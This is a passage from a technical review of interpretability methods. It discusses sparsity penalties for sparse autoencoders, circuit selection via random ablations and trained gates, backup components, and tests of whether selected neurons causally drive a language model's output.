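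An earlier method moves gradually from an L1 penalty towards a count of active features. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) use a penalty that raises each activation to a power p, which falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1, the penalty on an activation of 10 is 100 times the penalty on an activation of 0.1. At p = 0.2, it is only about 2.5 times as large. They also adjust λ as p changes to keep the overall strength of the penalty steady. In initial experiments, low values of p made training more likely to stop at a poor local solution, so they start at p = 1, where the L1 penalty is easier to optimise.

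Karvonen and colleagues tested this "p-annealing" on models trained to predict moves in chess and Othello, where the true position of every piece is known. SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently did better than those trained with a constant L1 penalty. They were about as good as gated SAEs at representing board properties with single latents, and needed less computation. But the best SAE of any type had an average F1 of only 0.48 at detecting whether a particular chess piece was on a particular square, compared with 0.98 for linear probes.

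Approximations to a count also differ in how they treat large activations. *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties* (2026) explains that the log penalty reduces shrinkage but doesn't eliminate it, because the penalty never stops rising. The minimax concave penalty becomes flat beyond a certain coefficient size, so it leaves large coefficients unshrunk. During training, however, a flat penalty has zero gradient, so it does nothing to reduce a large activation that the SAE doesn't need.

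### The wrong number of active latents

All these methods still require a choice of sparsity, and a better penalty can't correct a bad choice. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs limited to five active latents, when the correct number was 11. The SAE that had blended features had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the one with the correct feature directions (4.88).

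Blending two features into one direction can lower the error. Suppose feature A has a strength of 1, and a perpendicular feature B of the same strength is present in half the inputs that contain A but rarely appears without A. If the SAE can use only one latent, the correct direction for A gives an average squared error of 0.5 on inputs that contain A, because it misses B whenever B is present. Tilting the direction about 32 degrees towards B reduces the error to 0.19. If the SAE could use two latents, the correct directions would give no error, so tilting would not help.

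Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Features that tend to exclude each other also blend, with a negative sign, so a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of an unrelated topic.

This makes the adaptive elastic net SAE's lower explained variance hard to interpret. If the true number of active features is above the tested values, TopK may have scored better partly by blending features. The adaptive SAE may also have blended them. Its scores don't show which dictionary is closer to the true features.

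Too many active latents did less damage than too few. Many latents were still correct with a limit of 18, but a limit of five affected every latent. SAEs that began training with 20 active latents and gradually moved to 11 still learned the correct features, but those that began with two did not fully recover. This supports starting with a mild penalty, as adaptive methods with a warm-up do.

To detect when the limit on active latents is too low, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions. Blended latents share components, which raises this average. On artificial data, the average was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once the number of active latents fell below about 200, and sparse probes on the latents also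 worked best near that number. The average can be nearly flat over a wide range, so it is more useful for ruling out limits that are too low than for finding an exact value.

Some methods may find a suitable number of active latents without precise tuning. On the same artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs stayed near 11 active latents over a wide range of penalties. The adaptive lasso SAE tended to behave similarly when directions were independent, but it collapsed when they were correlated, so it is unreliable for estimating the number of features in a language model.

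### Dictionaries that cannot improve one step at a time

Training can also fail when the sparsity level is right. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study "partial minima". At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the dictionary cannot reduce the error as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features.

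The simplest example has two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as their average, while the second is dead. The total squared error is 1, although giving each feature its own latent would reduce it to 0. The gradients are zero, so ordinary training leaves the latents unchanged.

Tang and colleagues prove that many such arrangements exist. For any division of the features among latents that an encoder can produce, if at least one latent responds to several features, there is a partial minimum with that division and a positive error. The theorem doesn't establish how often training reaches such a minimum, and its loss function has no sparsity penalty, so it can't show whether adaptive penalties would help.

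It also relies on an approximation meant for inputs that rarely contain more than one feature. With 1,000 features, that means each should be active on at most 0.1% of inputs. In the artificial benchmark that accompanies the theory, each feature is active on about 1% of inputs, so an input contains about ten features on average.

SAE designs still differ widely in their results on this benchmark, which has 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. The SAEs have 16,000 latents. For 84.9% of the features, the TopK SAE had a latent with a similarity above 0.95. The SAE with an L1 penalty recovered no features by this measure, and the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.205. Random directions would score about 0.15, so the L1 SAE probably failed to train for reasons beyond shrinkage. An adaptive penalty would need to beat TopK on this benchmark as well as L1.

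An SAE can have low reconstruction error without having found the right features, even when it has no restrictive limit on active latents. Tang and colleagues give an example with four features in which the error is almost zero but none of the learned directions matches a true one. They suggest fixing some latents to known directions, which raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6%. They also reset dead latents while training an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered the final loss. Neither remedy changes the shape of the penalty, so a researcher could combine either one with adaptive weights.

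## Can reweighted ridge select the components of a circuit?

Adaptive ridge could help select a circuit in two ways. A researcher could ablate many random sets of components and run adaptive ridge on the results, or attach an adjustable gate to each component and train the gates under a reweighted penalty. No known study does either. The closest experiments use least squares, the lasso or other gate penalties, and they suggest that components which back each other up are a bigger obstacle than the choice of penalty.

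### Regression on random ablations

The regression approach has four steps:

1. Switch each component on with probability q and off otherwise, independently of the rest.
2. Run the model with the "off" components ablated and record its performance.
3. Repeat this for M random patterns.
4. Regress performance on the patterns, with one column of zeros and ones per component.

Each coefficient estimates how much performance changes on average when that component is switched on while the others vary at random.

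This design avoids much of the difficulty that correlated neurons cause for a probe. Two attention heads (the units that move information between words) may have almost identical activations, but their columns are nearly uncorrelated because the experimenter draws the patterns independently. So the rule that adaptive ridge imitates an L0 penalty four times as large should hold approximately if there are many more patterns than components. But adaptive ridge adds little in that case, because with uncorrelated columns it selects the same components as a single least-squares fit followed by a cutoff.

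Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used plain least squares in this way. In GPT-2, their components were 64,512 weight vectors. They set a random 2.5% of these to zero, 200,000 times, and fitted a separate regression for each of 1,000 short stories. On new patterns of zeroed vectors, predicted and actual results correlated at 0.85 on average. For Phi-2, with 55,552 components and 100,000 patterns, the correlation on yes-or-no questions was 0.66. Adding up individual effects therefore explains roughly 72% of the variation in GPT-2's results and 44% in Phi-2's.

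Regressions fitted to random ablations also predicted better than removing one component at a time. In an image classifier with 22,720 components, the correlation was 0.65 for the regression and 0.34 for single removals. But predictions get worse as the new ablation patterns differ more from those used for fitting. In a smaller image classifier, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of ablated components rose from 10% to 15%. A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, which is usually almost the whole model, so these regressions give little direct evidence about how a circuit performs alone.

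### Fewer patterns than components

Selection matters more when running the model takes a lot of compute and there are fewer ablation patterns than components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the lasso in this situation on six models with 512 to 1,920 attention heads. They ablated between 1% and 5% of the heads at a time, usually in 100 or 200 patterns, and selected the five heads whose ablation had the most negative estimated effects.

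In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the five heads selected for mathematics lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 41 percentage points on average over repeated runs. Accuracy on four general tests fell by only one point. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about six points. The table compares the lasso with searches that test every head separately. "Balanced" patterns ablate every head about equally often.

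| Method | Model evaluations | Drop in GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the most damaging head, five times over | 5,120 | 55.4 |
| Test each head once, take the top five | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Lasso, independent patterns | 200 | 39.5 |
| Lasso, balanced patterns | 100 | 48.4 |

The last row flatters the lasso, since the average over repeated runs was 40.6. With 300 patterns, the average rose to 52.4.

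The lists agreed less than these drops in accuracy suggest. With 100 patterns, the lasso found an average of a third of the five heads that ranked highest when tested separately, and with 300 patterns it found about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads caused most of the damage, so the order of the others depends largely on noise. The two strong heads are credible because an earlier study of arithmetic linked one to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

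The design also creates duplicates by chance. With 100 patterns and 2% of heads ablated each time, each head is off in only about two patterns. If the assignment is otherwise random, about 19% of the 1,024 heads are off in exactly the same two patterns as some other head. No regression can separate them. As with identical neurons, adaptive ridge might drop both or keep an arbitrary one, so drawing more patterns is the better remedy.

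A reweighted method might still improve on the plain lasso here. Candès and colleagues also had fewer measurements than candidates, and their signal-recovery results support reweighting but favour the multi-step adaptive lasso over adaptive ridge. Computing time is not a reason to prefer either, since a round of adaptive ridge with 200 patterns and 1,024 heads takes about 40 million multiplications, far less than a single run of the language model.

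The penalty also has less influence when researchers use the regression only to rank heads. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) fits a lasso to 200 random ablations of 1,152 heads and calls the additive model a ranking heuristic. If accuracy is measured from 0 to 1, the lasso penalty shrinks each effect by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Removing any one of a few heads harms performance on almost every task. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating one head in the second layer lowered average accuracy by 81 points in mathematics and 63 in programming. Bair and colleagues filtered out such "universal" heads afterwards. A researcher using adaptive ridge could instead leave them unpenalised, so that their large effects don't add noise to the other estimates.

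### Components that back each other up

Suppose a behaviour needs either of two components, A or B, so the output is 1 if at least one is on and 0 if both are off. Switching A on changes the output by 1 when B is off and has no effect when B is on. Since B is off with probability 1 − q, the average effect of A is 1 − q, and the same holds for B. The table shows how this effect depends on q, the share of components left on. Its last column gives the share of the output's variance that the two individual effects explain.

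| q | Effect of each component | Patterns with both off | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 in 2,500 | 4% |

At q = 0.9, a penalty may drop both components even though removing both destroys the behaviour. With a penalty that matches BIC, an effect survives if it exceeds

σ√(log M/[M q(1 − q)]),

where σ² is the variance that the individual effects leave unexplained. Suppose there are 200 patterns and the rest of the model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The cutoff is then about 0.17. A component with an effect of 0.2 and no backup stays on the list, while A and B, with effects of 0.1, usually drop out. An exact L0 search would make the same mistake, because the error comes from adding up separate effects.

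Bair and colleagues used a 2% ablation rate for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, 100 patterns would probably never switch off both members of a given pair, so two heads that fully replace each other would appear to do nothing. Switching off more components makes backups easier to detect, but it can damage the model so badly that individual effects disappear.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports partial backup among four heads in the first layer of a transformer. Removing all four lowered accuracy on a test task from 0.843 to 0.151, while removing four comparison heads left it at 0.847. Removing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247. These drops add up to 0.366, about half of the joint drop of 0.692. The smallest drop is no larger than the drop from removing a random set of heads, so a selection based on separate effects would probably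 omit that head. The experiment didn't test removing only the other three heads together, so it is unclear whether omitting it would be a mistake.

### Adding interactions

A regression can represent backups if it includes a column for each pair of components. If aᵢ and aⱼ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the column should be (aᵢ − q)(aⱼ − q). With independent patterns, this column is uncorrelated with the columns for individual components and other pairs, so the theory for uncorrelated candidates still applies approximately. In the example with q = 0.9, the pair column explains nine times as much variance as A or B does alone.

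Adding columns for pairs makes the list of candidates much longer. The 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B form 523,776 pairs, and larger backup groups would need columns for triples and beyond. Sparse-interaction methods are designed to find the important combinations without listing every combination.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees, to the results of random ablations. It then converts the trees into a list of individual and joint effects and keeps the largest. The method works best when important combinations contain smaller subsets that also matter. In the paper's tests on words and image patches, more than 80% of the relevant subsets were also among the largest effects. Backups satisfy this condition at q = 0.5, where each component alone explains as much variance as the pair column. At q = 0.9, the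 individual effects are much weaker, so the trees might miss the pair.

Butler and colleagues tested attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on history questions. They studied three layers at a time, or 96 heads, and used 5,000 random subsets in each experiment. When they pruned the heads each method ranked least useful, the model was consistently more accurate with ProxySPEX than with the lasso. The test set had only 111 questions, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about five points, but the advantage appeared in early, middle and late layers. Interactions also accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions within a layer.

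Bair and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared the methods on mathematics. Ablating the top five heads ranked by ProxySPEX lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 for the top five from their lasso. But they gave ProxySPEX only 500 ablation patterns, and two heads accounted for most of the possible drop in accuracy. Backup heads matter more when pruning many heads, because removing one head can make another essential.

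Adaptive ridge could be used in the last step of ProxySPEX, where a regression can re-estimate the selected effects. The trees would supply a list of a few hundred individual and joint effects, and adaptive ridge would shorten it. It could not recover a joint effect missing from that list.

### Training gates with a reweighted penalty

Gate training looks for a small set of components that is sufficient for the behaviour. Each component gets a gate g between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes

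g × (original activation) + (1 − g) × (replacement activation).

The replacement can be any of the values used in ablation, and the model's own weights stay fixed. With the penalty from adaptive ridge, the gates would minimise

L(g) + λ Σ wⱼgⱼ², with wⱼ = 1/(gⱼ² + δ²),

where L(g) measures how much the gated model's output differs from the original. The researcher would train the gates for some steps, update the weights and repeat.

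The arithmetic for one coefficient also applies to a gate if closing it increases the loss smoothly. Suppose the loss is c(1 − g)², so closing the gate completely raises the loss by c. This is the earlier problem with b = 1 and K = λ/c, so the gate stays open if c is greater than 4λ. With c = 20λ, it settles at 0.95, and with c = 5λ, at 0.72. An open gate never settles below 0.5, so in this simple case a cutoff of 0.5 separates open gates from closed ones. The researcher would then set the open gates to 1 and measure the loss again, which corresponds to refitting without a penalty.

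In a real network, the loss is a nonlinear function of all the gates together. The argument that each round lowers a log penalty doesn't depend on the form of the loss, so it still holds if the gradient steps reduce the weighted objective. But each round may now have several local minima, and there is no formula for the best gates. The factor of four and the theorems about finding the true support no longer apply.

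*Proximal Iteration for Nonlinear Adaptive Lasso* (2024) describes reweighting for nonlinear models as alternating between the coefficients and their penalty weights. The version for squared penalties would minimise

L(g) + λ Σ [wⱼ(gⱼ² + δ²) − log wⱼ].

For fixed gates, the best weight is 1/(gⱼ² + δ²), as in adaptive ridge. A researcher can therefore monitor a single objective during training, although the local minima remain.

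Gate training would tend to keep one of two backup components, whereas a regression on random ablations might drop both. Suppose two gated components produce the output 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂), and the loss is c times the squared distance of this output from 1. The log penalty has no stable solution with both gates open. If one gate becomes slightly larger, the other closes, and with c = 20λ the open gate settles at 0.95. The resulting circuit is sufficient, but it omits a component that could do the same job, and different initial gate values could lead training to keep that component instead.

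### Why gates must end near 0 or 1

A partly open gate doesn't show whether a component belongs to the circuit. It passes later layers a mixture of two activations that the model may never produce by itself, and those layers may respond unexpectedly. A circuit that works with gates at 0.4 may fail when the researcher rounds them to 0.

Half-open gates can also lower the penalty without removing any components. Many models rescale activations before each layer. If closing a gate replaces an activation with zero, and everything that feeds into the rescaling has a gate, then halving all the gates leaves the result almost unchanged. The log penalty would still fall, so training could shrink all the gates together without selecting any. Replacing activations with those from another input to the model avoids this problem, because closing a gate then adds misleading information.

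Hard-concrete gates, which several circuit studies use, make exact zeros and ones likely. During training, each gate is random. In the version that Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use, the computer draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = sigmoid(⅔ log[u/(1 − u)] + a), then g = 1.2s − 0.1,

and it replaces any g below 0 with 0 and any g above 1 with 1. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts a. With a = 0, the gate is exactly 0 or 1 in only about 5% of draws. With a = 4 it is exactly 1 in about 92% of draws, and with a = −4 it is exactly 0 equally often.

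The probability that a gate is nonzero changes smoothly with a, so training can penalise the expected number of nonzero gates. This is a more direct substitute for a count than the log penalty, but the random draws add noise to training. Adaptive ridge would avoid that noise, but it would leave gates at intermediate values such as 0.72.

### Circuits that trained gates have found

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) used hard-concrete gates to look for the fewest hidden units whose replacement would reverse a model's preference between singular and plural verbs. The model was an LSTM, an older type of language model, with 1,300 hidden units. Replacing five units at the subject of the sentence reversed the preference in 88.8% of cases. In a test of gender bias, replacing 5.7 units on average switched the preferred pronoun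 in 95.8% of cases.

Over 25 runs on verbs, the method selected three units every time and three others in 32%, 44% and 56% of runs. One of these less reliable units was also one of the two that an earlier study found by testing units separately. De Cao and colleagues also learned the replacement values, some of which were −1.00, the lower limit for such a unit. Their experiment therefore shows which units can control the verb, but the model may not normally use them at such extreme values.

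Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts gates on connections instead of components. A closed gate replaces what one component receives from another with the value from an altered input. Training gradually raises the target share of closed gates, and at the end gates above a threshold such as 0.5 count as open. The method had trouble reaching very sparse circuits with gates on connections alone, so it also uses gates that can close all of a component's outgoing connections.

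One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The table compares Edge Pruning on GPT-2 with ACDC, which tests connections one by one, and EAP, which estimates all their effects from gradients. Each method's circuit omitted about 96.6% of the connections. The mismatch is the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs and the full model's, where 0 means they are identical.

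| Method | Mismatch, 200 examples | Seconds, 200 examples | Mismatch, 100,000 examples | Seconds, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

Part of Edge Pruning's advantage probably comes from training the gates together, since the usefulness of a connection depends on which others remain. The methods performed more similarly on two simpler tasks. This comparison supports joint optimisation, but it doesn't show that hard-concrete gates are better than reweighted ones.

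Edge Pruning also works on larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million connections, it found a circuit of 1,041 connections for evaluating logical expressions. Although the circuit was nearly as accurate as the full model (79.25% compared with 82%), the two gave different answers in 10% of cases.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another way to get small circuits is to change the model so that fewer components share each task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then pruned each model on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string.

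Gao and colleagues use gates that are exactly 0 or 1 whenever the model runs. A closed gate replaces an activation with its average. Because a step function has no useful gradient, they update the gates with the gradient of a smooth function instead. The training objective combines task loss and circuit size, and they report the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed loss, usually 0.15. A researcher could use adaptive ridge in the same way by raising λ until the rounded circuit just meets the loss target, without guessing the number of components in advance.

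At equal loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models of similar ability. Both were pruned with the same method, so the difference came from the models. The sparse circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) similarly found that training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse reduced the number of heads needed to explain one prompt from 61 to nine. Training a sparser model may therefore shrink circuits more than improving the penalty used to select their components.

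The pruning by Gao and colleagues left some nodes with almost no effect, which they removed by hand. In a few cases they also merged redundant nodes and rescaled the one that remained. Gates limited to 0 and 1 cannot rescale a node, so closing one of two copies halves their combined signal. A reweighted gate could rise above 1 to compensate, as a regression coefficient does when a duplicate variable is removed. But the resulting circuit would then contain a stronger version of the component than the original model has.

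### What a direct comparison would need

A direct comparison should start with circuits that are known in advance, which Tracr provides by compiling simple algorithms into small transformers. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two Tracr circuits, one for reversing a list and one for calculating the share of x's in a sequence, and it recovered both perfectly. These models have only two or three layers and don't process natural language. Because Edge Pruning's results were perfect, these tests also can't show that another method is more accurate, so a harder test should include backup components whose roles are known.

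*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides a more realistic model with known units. The five-layer model generates children's stories, and only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active on any word. For 14 of 15 prompts, the researchers found circuits of at most 50 neurons that reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word, and the median size was 12. But they found these circuits by search, so the circuits are not known to be correct. In their main example, removing all 11 circuit neurons still left about a fifth of the original probability, which suggests that other neurons also contribute.

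A comparison using random ablations should give every method the same patterns and results. It should include adaptive ridge, the plain and reweighted lasso, and least squares with a cutoff, each with and without pair columns. It should also vary q and the number of patterns, because backups become almost undetectable when few components are off. The main score should be the number of correct and false selections. The researcher should also ablate the selected components together on new inputs, since ablating them one at a time can miss backups.

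When comparing methods for learning gates, researchers should use the same loss, replacement activations, starting values and training time for each method. They should round every gate to 0 or 1 before comparing circuits of equal size, and repeat each run from several sets of starting values. Results with unrounded gates would favour methods that leave many gates between 0 and 1.

The regression comparison would also take little compute on existing models. Bair and colleagues have released their code, and a researcher who saves the ablation patterns and accuracies can try every penalty without running the language model again. Those models have no known circuit, so the comparison would test how stable and how damaging the selected heads are, but not whether the list of heads is complete.

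## Is the selected set what the model uses, and can a person read it?

Adaptive ridge can select neurons that predict a label almost perfectly and still miss the ones that affect the model's output. It works only from activations and labels, so a researcher has to intervene on the model to find out which neurons affect its output. Readability needs a separate test, because even on a short list, every neuron may respond to many unrelated things.

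### A good predictor with no effect

Suppose neurons A and B both carry a French signal with a variance of 1. A also contains noise with a variance of 0.1, and B contains noise with a variance of 0.2, so the correlation between the two neurons is 0.87. The later layers use only B, but a probe for the French signal would favour A because it has less noise.

With K = 0.1, the first round of adaptive ridge gives neuron A a standardised coefficient of 0.56 and neuron B 0.39. By the fifth round B's coefficient has fallen to about 0.006, and A's eventually settles at 0.83. The method has kept A, which the model doesn't use, and dropped B, which it does. An exact search with the matching L0 penalty would make the same choice.

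Four tests can reveal the mistake:

- **Remove the set.** Ablate the selected neurons and measure how much the behaviour suffers.
- **Keep only the set.** Ablate every other candidate and measure how much of the behaviour remains.
- **Compare with random sets.** Repeat both tests with random sets of the same size. These should come from the same layer and have similar average activations, since removing large activations can do damage whatever they encode.
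- **Swap a member for its rival.** Replace a selected neuron with one that is strongly correlated with it, then repeat the tests.

Here is how A and B would do:

| Measure | A, selected | B, its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the French signal explained | 91% | 83% |
| Effect on the output left after removing it | 100% | 0% |
| Effect on the output left when keeping only it | 0% | 100% |

Removing A has no more effect than removing a random neuron, which shows that something is wrong. Only the swap identifies B as the neuron that matters. If either neuron could back up the other, the researcher would also have to remove both together.

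Some selected neurons have failed the removal test in practice. Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating single neurons for a person's gender or occupation had very little effect. They suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier, so that these neurons merely respond to it, or that other neurons may compensate for the loss. They also suggest finding redundant neurons by iterative pruning, which means excluding the selected neurons and fitting the probe again. A researcher could do this with adaptive ridge and then ablate all the selected neurons together. A large joint effect would point to redundancy, while a small one would better fit the idea that the neurons merely respond to the fact, although backups in other layers could also produce it.

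The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse transformers passed the first two tests. They could perform the tasks on their own, and removing only their few nodes from the model severely impaired performance.

### Why activations can't settle the question

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that the problem is not specific to any selection method. Their simplest example has two activations that are always equal and an output that depends only on the second. A probe on the first activation predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is zero.

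More data of the same kind would not help. If the two activations are always equal, we can't tell from the data whether the output copies the first, copies the second or averages the two. Ablation can distinguish these cases because it makes the activations differ. Guo and colleagues generalise this limitation to any statistic that uses only activations and outputs, including correlations and probe coefficients. Without further assumptions about the model, such a statistic can't determine even the sign of an intervention's effect when the intervention moves the activations in a direction the data don't cover.

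A researcher with access to the model can estimate the effect from its gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation. The estimate, which Guo and colleagues call the attribution, is

attribution = average over prompts of (change in activations) · (gradient of the output).

This takes one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation that training uses.

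They compared attributions with probe predictions for SAE latents in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. The probes predicted the model's own output, so a mismatch between the model and a researcher's labels can't explain the probes' errors. For latents with large probe coefficients, the attribution almost exactly matched the measured effect of a small change along the latent's direction, while the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times that effect.

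Gradients predicted the direction of the effect of ablating a single latent in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and probes did so in 17% to 35%. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the probes, because it counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. In three of the four models, about a third of the selected latents had an effect but a probe prediction near zero. Almost all of these latents were inactive on the last word of the prompt, which was the only word the probe covered. Such cases were rare in Llama, but the probes still got only 35% right there.

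Sets of up to ten latents chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. Among the methods that use only activations and outputs, the best was one that accounts for dependence between candidates. It beat attribution on average in one of the four models.

Gradient-based attribution estimates the effects of small changes, so it can't replace ablation. When Guo and colleagues pushed latents to five times their highest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half the actual effect in most cases. Attribution is more useful for finding correlated neurons that the selection missed. A researcher could run adaptive ridge, compute attributions for all the neurons strongly correlated with the selected ones, and ablate those with the largest values. In the example of A and B, this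 would find B.

### Latents with the right direction that never fire

SAE latents can also fail in the opposite way, by pointing in a feature's direction but staying inactive when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a small artificial model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions. The model learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a recovery. Bal then presented each feature alone, ablated its matched latent and measured the effect on the output.

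In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired in 500 samples that contained their feature, compared with two of the 22 in a good SAE. The abstract describes the 17, or 77%, as features that passed the 0.90 threshold. This can't be right, because SAEs with the same settings as the poor one recovered only about 11% of the features on average, or two or three of the 22, and Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed.

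A second run with stricter control of random variation gives more reliable figures. The poor SAE recovered 18 of the 22 features, and three of the matched latents never fired. The good SAE recovered all 22, but two of its matched latents never fired, even though their directions matched the features with similarities above 0.999.

These failures occurred because the model had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE had learned one latent for each line. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the latent fired for one feature and never for the other. Ablating it had no effect on the second feature, but pushing the model's activations in the direction opposite to the latent's strongly and specifically increased that feature in the output.

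Adaptive ridge would be unlikely to select such a latent, because its activation hardly predicts the second feature. This keeps a monitoring tool from relying on a latent that never fires, but a researcher who wants to control the model might miss a useful direction.

Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven latents passed, and one of them never fired. With so few cases, the true share of passing latents that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%.

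### Fine-tuning as a test of selection

Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *MechSparse*, tested whether components selected for their causal effect on a task are the best place to fine-tune a model. They used Ministral-8B, an open language model, whose main task was to find names in Swahili text and list them with their types and positions in JSON, a strict data format. They scored each attention head and MLP layer by putting its activation from the original text into a run on an altered text and measuring how far this restored the right answer. They then trained small add-on weights only at the chosen components.

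The causally selected components reached an F1 score of 0.511 over three runs. Components with the largest average activations scored 0.539, those with the largest weights 0.496 and randomly chosen ones 0.433. In two smaller experiments, one with a larger training budget and one on translation, causal selection again did not score highest.

The altered texts help explain the result. They had different names or types, so components that respond to such differences got higher causal scores. A component that produces brackets and field names in the same way for the original and altered texts would score almost zero, even though the task also required correct formatting.

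This is weak evidence about faithfulness. Fine-tuning changes what a component does, so a component may be a good place to train even if it played no part in the task before. Ha Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the task depends on a small number of components.

### When several answers are right

Even a complete set of interventions may leave more than one possible explanation of a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits in it computed XOR perfectly on their own. Even within a single circuit, the activations were consistent with several ways of assigning logical steps to neurons.

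They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its internal variables under intervention. Two different algorithms each matched the network perfectly in several places. An L0 penalty would rule out the larger circuits, but it can't choose between circuits of the same size. No one knows whether larger models have as many equivalent circuits, because it isn't possible to check every circuit in them.

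Some disagreement between circuits is sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a follow-up to this work, treats a circuit as an estimate. The researcher averages each component's score over a sample of inputs and applies a cutoff, so the result depends on the sample and the cutoff as well as the model. According to the paper, researchers seldom report uncertainty or stability for circuits.

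*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes three kinds of variation in the results of EAP-IG, a leading method that scores connections with gradients. The circuits it found changed when the researchers drew new prompts of the same kind, but a better estimator substantially reduced this variation. The circuits also changed when the researchers rephrased the prompts, because different templates tend to activate different circuits. A set of connections that is stable across samples from one template may therefore be correct for that template but incomplete for the task. Finally, a circuit that was faithful on average could score much worse on individual prompts, but the paper attributes many of the worst scores to how faithfulness is defined rather than to flaws in the circuit.

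If several sets are equally good, recovery could mean finding any one of them, which is enough for prediction, or finding all of them. Méloux and colleagues point out that one can take a pragmatic view and ask only that an explanation predict or control the model. Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter criteria or a combination of several kinds of evidence.

Another reply is to report the equivalent sets. For each selected neuron, a researcher can try every unselected neuron in its place, refit the probe and list the replacements that perform almost as well on new text. With ten selected neurons in a layer of 8,192, this means about 82,000 small regressions. The result might be "C, together with either A or B". Changing one neuron at a time can miss sets that differ in several members, so it helps to also include the solutions found from random starting weights.

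The alternatives also need to be ablated, because neurons that predict equally well may affect the output differently. A and B would both appear on the list, but only ablating B would change the output. If ablating any one of several alternatives has the same effect, choosing among them would be arbitrary, so the whole list should be reported.

### Do separate SAEs contain the same latents?

SAEs add another kind of non-uniqueness, since training the same SAE twice from different random starting values gives two different lists of candidates. *Position* measures the difference by pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity of their directions. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, this average was about 0.80.

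Common latents were more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest. A probe for an unusual property is therefore more likely to select latents that another SAE would not contain.

A low score doesn't always mean the latents are wrong. In the earlier example of SAEs with twice as many latents as true features, the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those from another run, because several latents could match the same feature. Two SAEs could also agree and both be wrong, if the same wrong setting made them blend features in the same way.

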